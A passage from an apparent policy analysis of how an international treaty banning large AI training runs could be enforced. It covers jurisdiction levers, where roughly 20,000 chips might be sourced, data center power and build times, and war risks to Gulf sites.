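| Chips are Chinese-made | Most American control over supply | Duties on the parent and staff; sales bans | Garpiya |
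| Model stays in-house | Sales bans | Duties on the parent and staff; chip controls; a ban on use at home | Lipetsk |
| Host government is a partner | The host's help with evidence, arrests and stopping the run | Duties on the parent and staff; sales bans; chip controls, if the host needs more chips | Lipetsk |

A project that combined all four changes would leave the treaty's members with little basis for jurisdiction beyond the founders' nationality. Few private firms could arrange that, but a government with its own chips and a willing ally might.

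### Where a firm could find 20,000 chips

Most of the world's AI chips are in states that would have to join such a treaty for it to work. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves roughly 18 percent for everyone else. Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 11 percent by electricity use but only 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. It puts Europe's share at around 5 percent.

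The run in this example would need about 0.15 percent of the world's AI data center capacity. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, so the run's 2,500 servers would need about 36 megawatts, or perhaps 45 with cooling. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the beginning of 2026.

The firm's difficulty would be finding enough free chips in one place. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. That is about fifteen times what the run needs, but customers have already reserved much of the region's capacity for years to come. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants, so a handful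 of inspectors could watch nearly all of it if Malaysia cooperated.

In a country without a suitable data center, somebody would have to build one. Europe 2031 predicts that large sites will take several years even under optimistic assumptions. A 45-megawatt site could be much quicker. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for power. It also didn't need export licences, because it was building in the United States. In the UAE, which had money, land and the support of both the US and Emirati governments, the first chips arrived about a year after construction began.

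War is another risk, particularly in the Gulf. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted that September, according to The Straits Times. Officials now expect to spread most of the 5-gigawatt campus across the country and are considering putting some of it underground. A firm that lost its data center halfway through a run could resume from a saved copy of the model, but it would need another 20,000 chips.

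These limits leave few places where a firm could move quickly. Besides the two Gulf states, Europe 2031 lists India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil as having gigawatt-scale plans, and Australia, Malaysia and Japan as having plans for several hundred megawatts. Nearly all of these countries depend on American chips. Another state could still decide to host banned training, but the treaty's members would probably have a year or more to notice the construction and respond.
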